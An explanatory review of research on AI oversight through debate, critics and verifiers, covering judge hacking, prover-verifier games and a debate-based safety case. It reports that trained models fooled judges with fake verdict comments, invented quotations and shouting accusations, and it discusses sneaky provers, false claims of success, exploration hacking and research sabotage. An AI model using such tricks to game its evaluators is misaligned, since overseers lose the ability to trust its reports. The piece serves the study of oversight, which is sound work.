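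In the baseline transcripts, Alice won approval by inserting comments made to look like the judge's verdict or Bob's. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not become dominant in the debates, though Alice still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

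Debate also slowed Alice's training, because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable and only half of each batch trained her. This could explain some of the delay in judge hacking. It is a less convincing explanation for the long plateau, since matches between earlier and later versions of Alice suggested that she had stopped improving by then.

The researchers also tried other remedies that did not use a critic. When the judge compared two solutions, judge hacking came sooner than in the baseline. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

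### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which stopped Bob from dominating. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

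The 150-word limit may leave Bob unable to explain a subtle error, and it blocks only the exploit that the researchers had noticed. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to 50 words, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply to the critique, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without her reply. But she too learned to write in capitals and accuse her opponent, and the transcripts don't show that the improvement came from more careful argument.

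Instructions had little influence when training rewarded the opposite behavior. The researchers told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and he stopped conceding. Training could also override bad instructions. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test because a written instruction is easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

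Bob couldn't make full use of his ability when the researchers rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He improved only slowly under that reward, although he learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so directly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### When the critic misleads the judge

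Another team got a less encouraging result from a concurrent experiment with a similar design. They trained a Qwen model on easier competition problems, with a weaker model as judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training only requires correct answers to get more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer gets four times the average reward of a wrong one. But the judge would be a poor guide to which answers to act on, because it would reject 80% of the correct ones.

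The team blamed the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and also give the critic the last word. They suggested penalising critiques that the other side can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their closing statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the problems the team used. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they were also easy to judge, so the team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, both players still had a lot of mathematics to learn.

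Problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Bob had the same incentive in the Gemini experiment, and he too overwhelmed the judge until the researchers limited his words. A critic may gain more from finding real errors when problems are harder, but it is still rewarded for inventing errors.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported in 2026 that a critic helped but that optimising the critic added almost nothing. The group imitated training without actually training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The group then favoured the solutions that scored best and the critiques that lowered the score most.

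This method is called best-of-$n$ selection. Suppose someone draws $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of ending up with the solution ranked $k$-th from the bottom is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. More selection therefore lowers accuracy if the judge gives its highest scores to wrong answers. This happened on the programming questions when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the decline, but selecting the most damaging critiques made little further difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming questions and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

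One of the programming questions shows what a better critique could do. It asked for the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. The proposed formula was $NM(NM+N-1)$, which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critic tested this case and also got 6, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. Another critic got 4 and called it a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Both critics were wrong. The answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge correctly rejected the formula, but it relied on a faulty calculation.

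Arcadia's results conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, and a better critic may become useful only after much stronger pressure on the solutions.

Best-of-$n$ selection also treats each question separately, so unlike training, it can't teach a model a trick that works on all of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their training problems, its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough for selecting among 50 solutions but fail once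 the model has learned a general way to fool it.

### The judge's quality or the gap in ability

If the capability gap determines judge hacking, an overseer will lose its advantage as systems improve, even if it stays just as good at recognising errors. Engels and colleagues' model of oversight suggests that the gap matters. Weakening the judge sped up judge hacking in the Gemini experiment, but this result can't separate the effect of the judge's lower quality from the effect of the wider gap.

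*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared 12 combinations of a model in training and a fixed judge on school mathematics problems. The models in training had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. Wang measured the judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. At the start, every judge had a threshold at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted wrong answers.

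| Model in training | Judge | Judge's AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% |

To compare the depth of judge hacking, Wang calculated how far each judge had moved from its initial false acceptance rate $a_0$ towards accepting everything:

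$$h = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

For the 3B judge in the table, this is (0.86 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. Across the 12 combinations, better judges were hacked less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and depth. The correlation between the capability gap and depth was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be chance.

In one comparison, the 3B judge's $h$ reached one half after about 26 training steps against the 0.5B model, while the 7B judge's took about 90 against the 1.5B model, even though the gap was larger in the first pair. This contradicts the idea that the size of the gap determines how long a judge resists. But Wang's gap measure is partly based on the judge's AUC, and 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

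These results provide very little evidence about a weak overseer checking a strong system. All the models were small, the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model in training. The exception, Qwen3 0.6B, solved the problems about as well as the model it judged (58.5% compared with 61%). There was no sign that its smaller size mattered, but the judge it was compared with already accepted nearly everything by the end, so the smaller judge could hardly have accepted more.

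Training against these judges did not make the models noticeably better at mathematics either. No combination gained more than four percentage points on new problems, whereas rewarding the 1.5B model based on the true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The errors the judges missed were often ordinary. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, an error that an overseer with a calculator would have caught.

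### Training for answers that are easy to check

The judges described so far stayed fixed while the system learned. Developers could also train the judge, or train the system to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did both at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family.

A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, so it learned from the errors that had fooled earlier verifiers. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find an error that fooled the verifier.

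People also checked solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When a model was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as the untrained model's and were more often correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

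The method depended on the difference in size between the verifier and the prover. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small model could not check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they could not rule out poor training settings. A weaker overseer may therefore be better than an equal one if its mistakes are harder to predict. However, the researchers needed the true answers to train both models, so the method does not by itself cover questions nobody can answer.

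### Spending more computation on checking

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on mathematical proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model.

Their verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the reason, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified the grade. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the checking model, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

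The proof writer also had to grade its own work. Leaving aside formatting, its reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of the writer's explanation. If the verifier grades a proof 0, the writer earns 0.24 for admitting and explaining the flaw, and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. This rewards honesty about flaws the verifier can find. If the verifier misses the flaw and grades the proof 1, a false claim of success can earn the full reward.

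As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each new proof many times. If it reported a flaw in enough of those readings, and the checking model confirmed the flaw, the proof got the low grade. If it found no real flaw in any reading, the proof got a 1. Doubtful cases were sent to experts or dropped from the data. Shao and colleagues then used these grades to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with expert judgment.

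Like other repeated checks, this procedure doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier can't recognise. It would label a proof with that flaw as good and train the next verifier to make the same mistake.

The final results showed little sign of this. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and human experts checked its best proofs. But the experiment did not test a weaker overseer. The proof writer started each round as a copy of the verifier, so the experiment shows that a model's ability to check proofs can stay ahead of its ability to write them.

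### What a safety case would still have to assume

A judge that stays accurate through training is not enough to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research in a sealed data centre inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer must also show that training has taught it to debate well, that winning debates requires mostly correct answers, that this remains true in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. According to the paper, this argument is not strong with current techniques.

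An agent that debates well in training may still have avoided some strategies. Training can't reinforce a good counterargument that the agent never tries, and the agent might avoid one deliberately to keep people from learning about it, which is called exploration hacking. The developer would need evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards, for example by using a trusted model's attempts to estimate how much reward the agent should find. Nobody yet knows how to reliably guarantee this.

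The human judgments behind the reward must also be good enough. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training will exploit a consistent bias. Because people can't judge every debate, the sketch uses another model to imitate their judgments, and it must represent their views accurately. The sketch also relies on prover-estimator debate, which needs stable arguments. A debater could exploit this method by using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, since a judge who sees only one part would not notice.

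To keep the agent from drifting after release, debates would continue to check its work and supply new training signal. This takes time, so the agent must not be able to do serious harm before the next update. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions between updates and an average of 0.5% of them, or ten, are bad. If sabotage requires 100 bad actions, the chance of it is at most 10%, even if bad actions tend to cluster. If sabotage requires only five, the average error rate doesn't limit the chance of it.

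*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how researchers use such safety cases. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that work on AI alignment has tended to produce a justification after development is finished. The debate sketch includes checks during use, but it starts from a list of threats and works out only one, research sabotage, in detail.

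The sketch applies only where a few bad actions can't cause unacceptable harm. According to the sketch, this condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, retraining after an error could come too late, and the developer would need evidence that the agent will not behave differently in situations that training did not cover.
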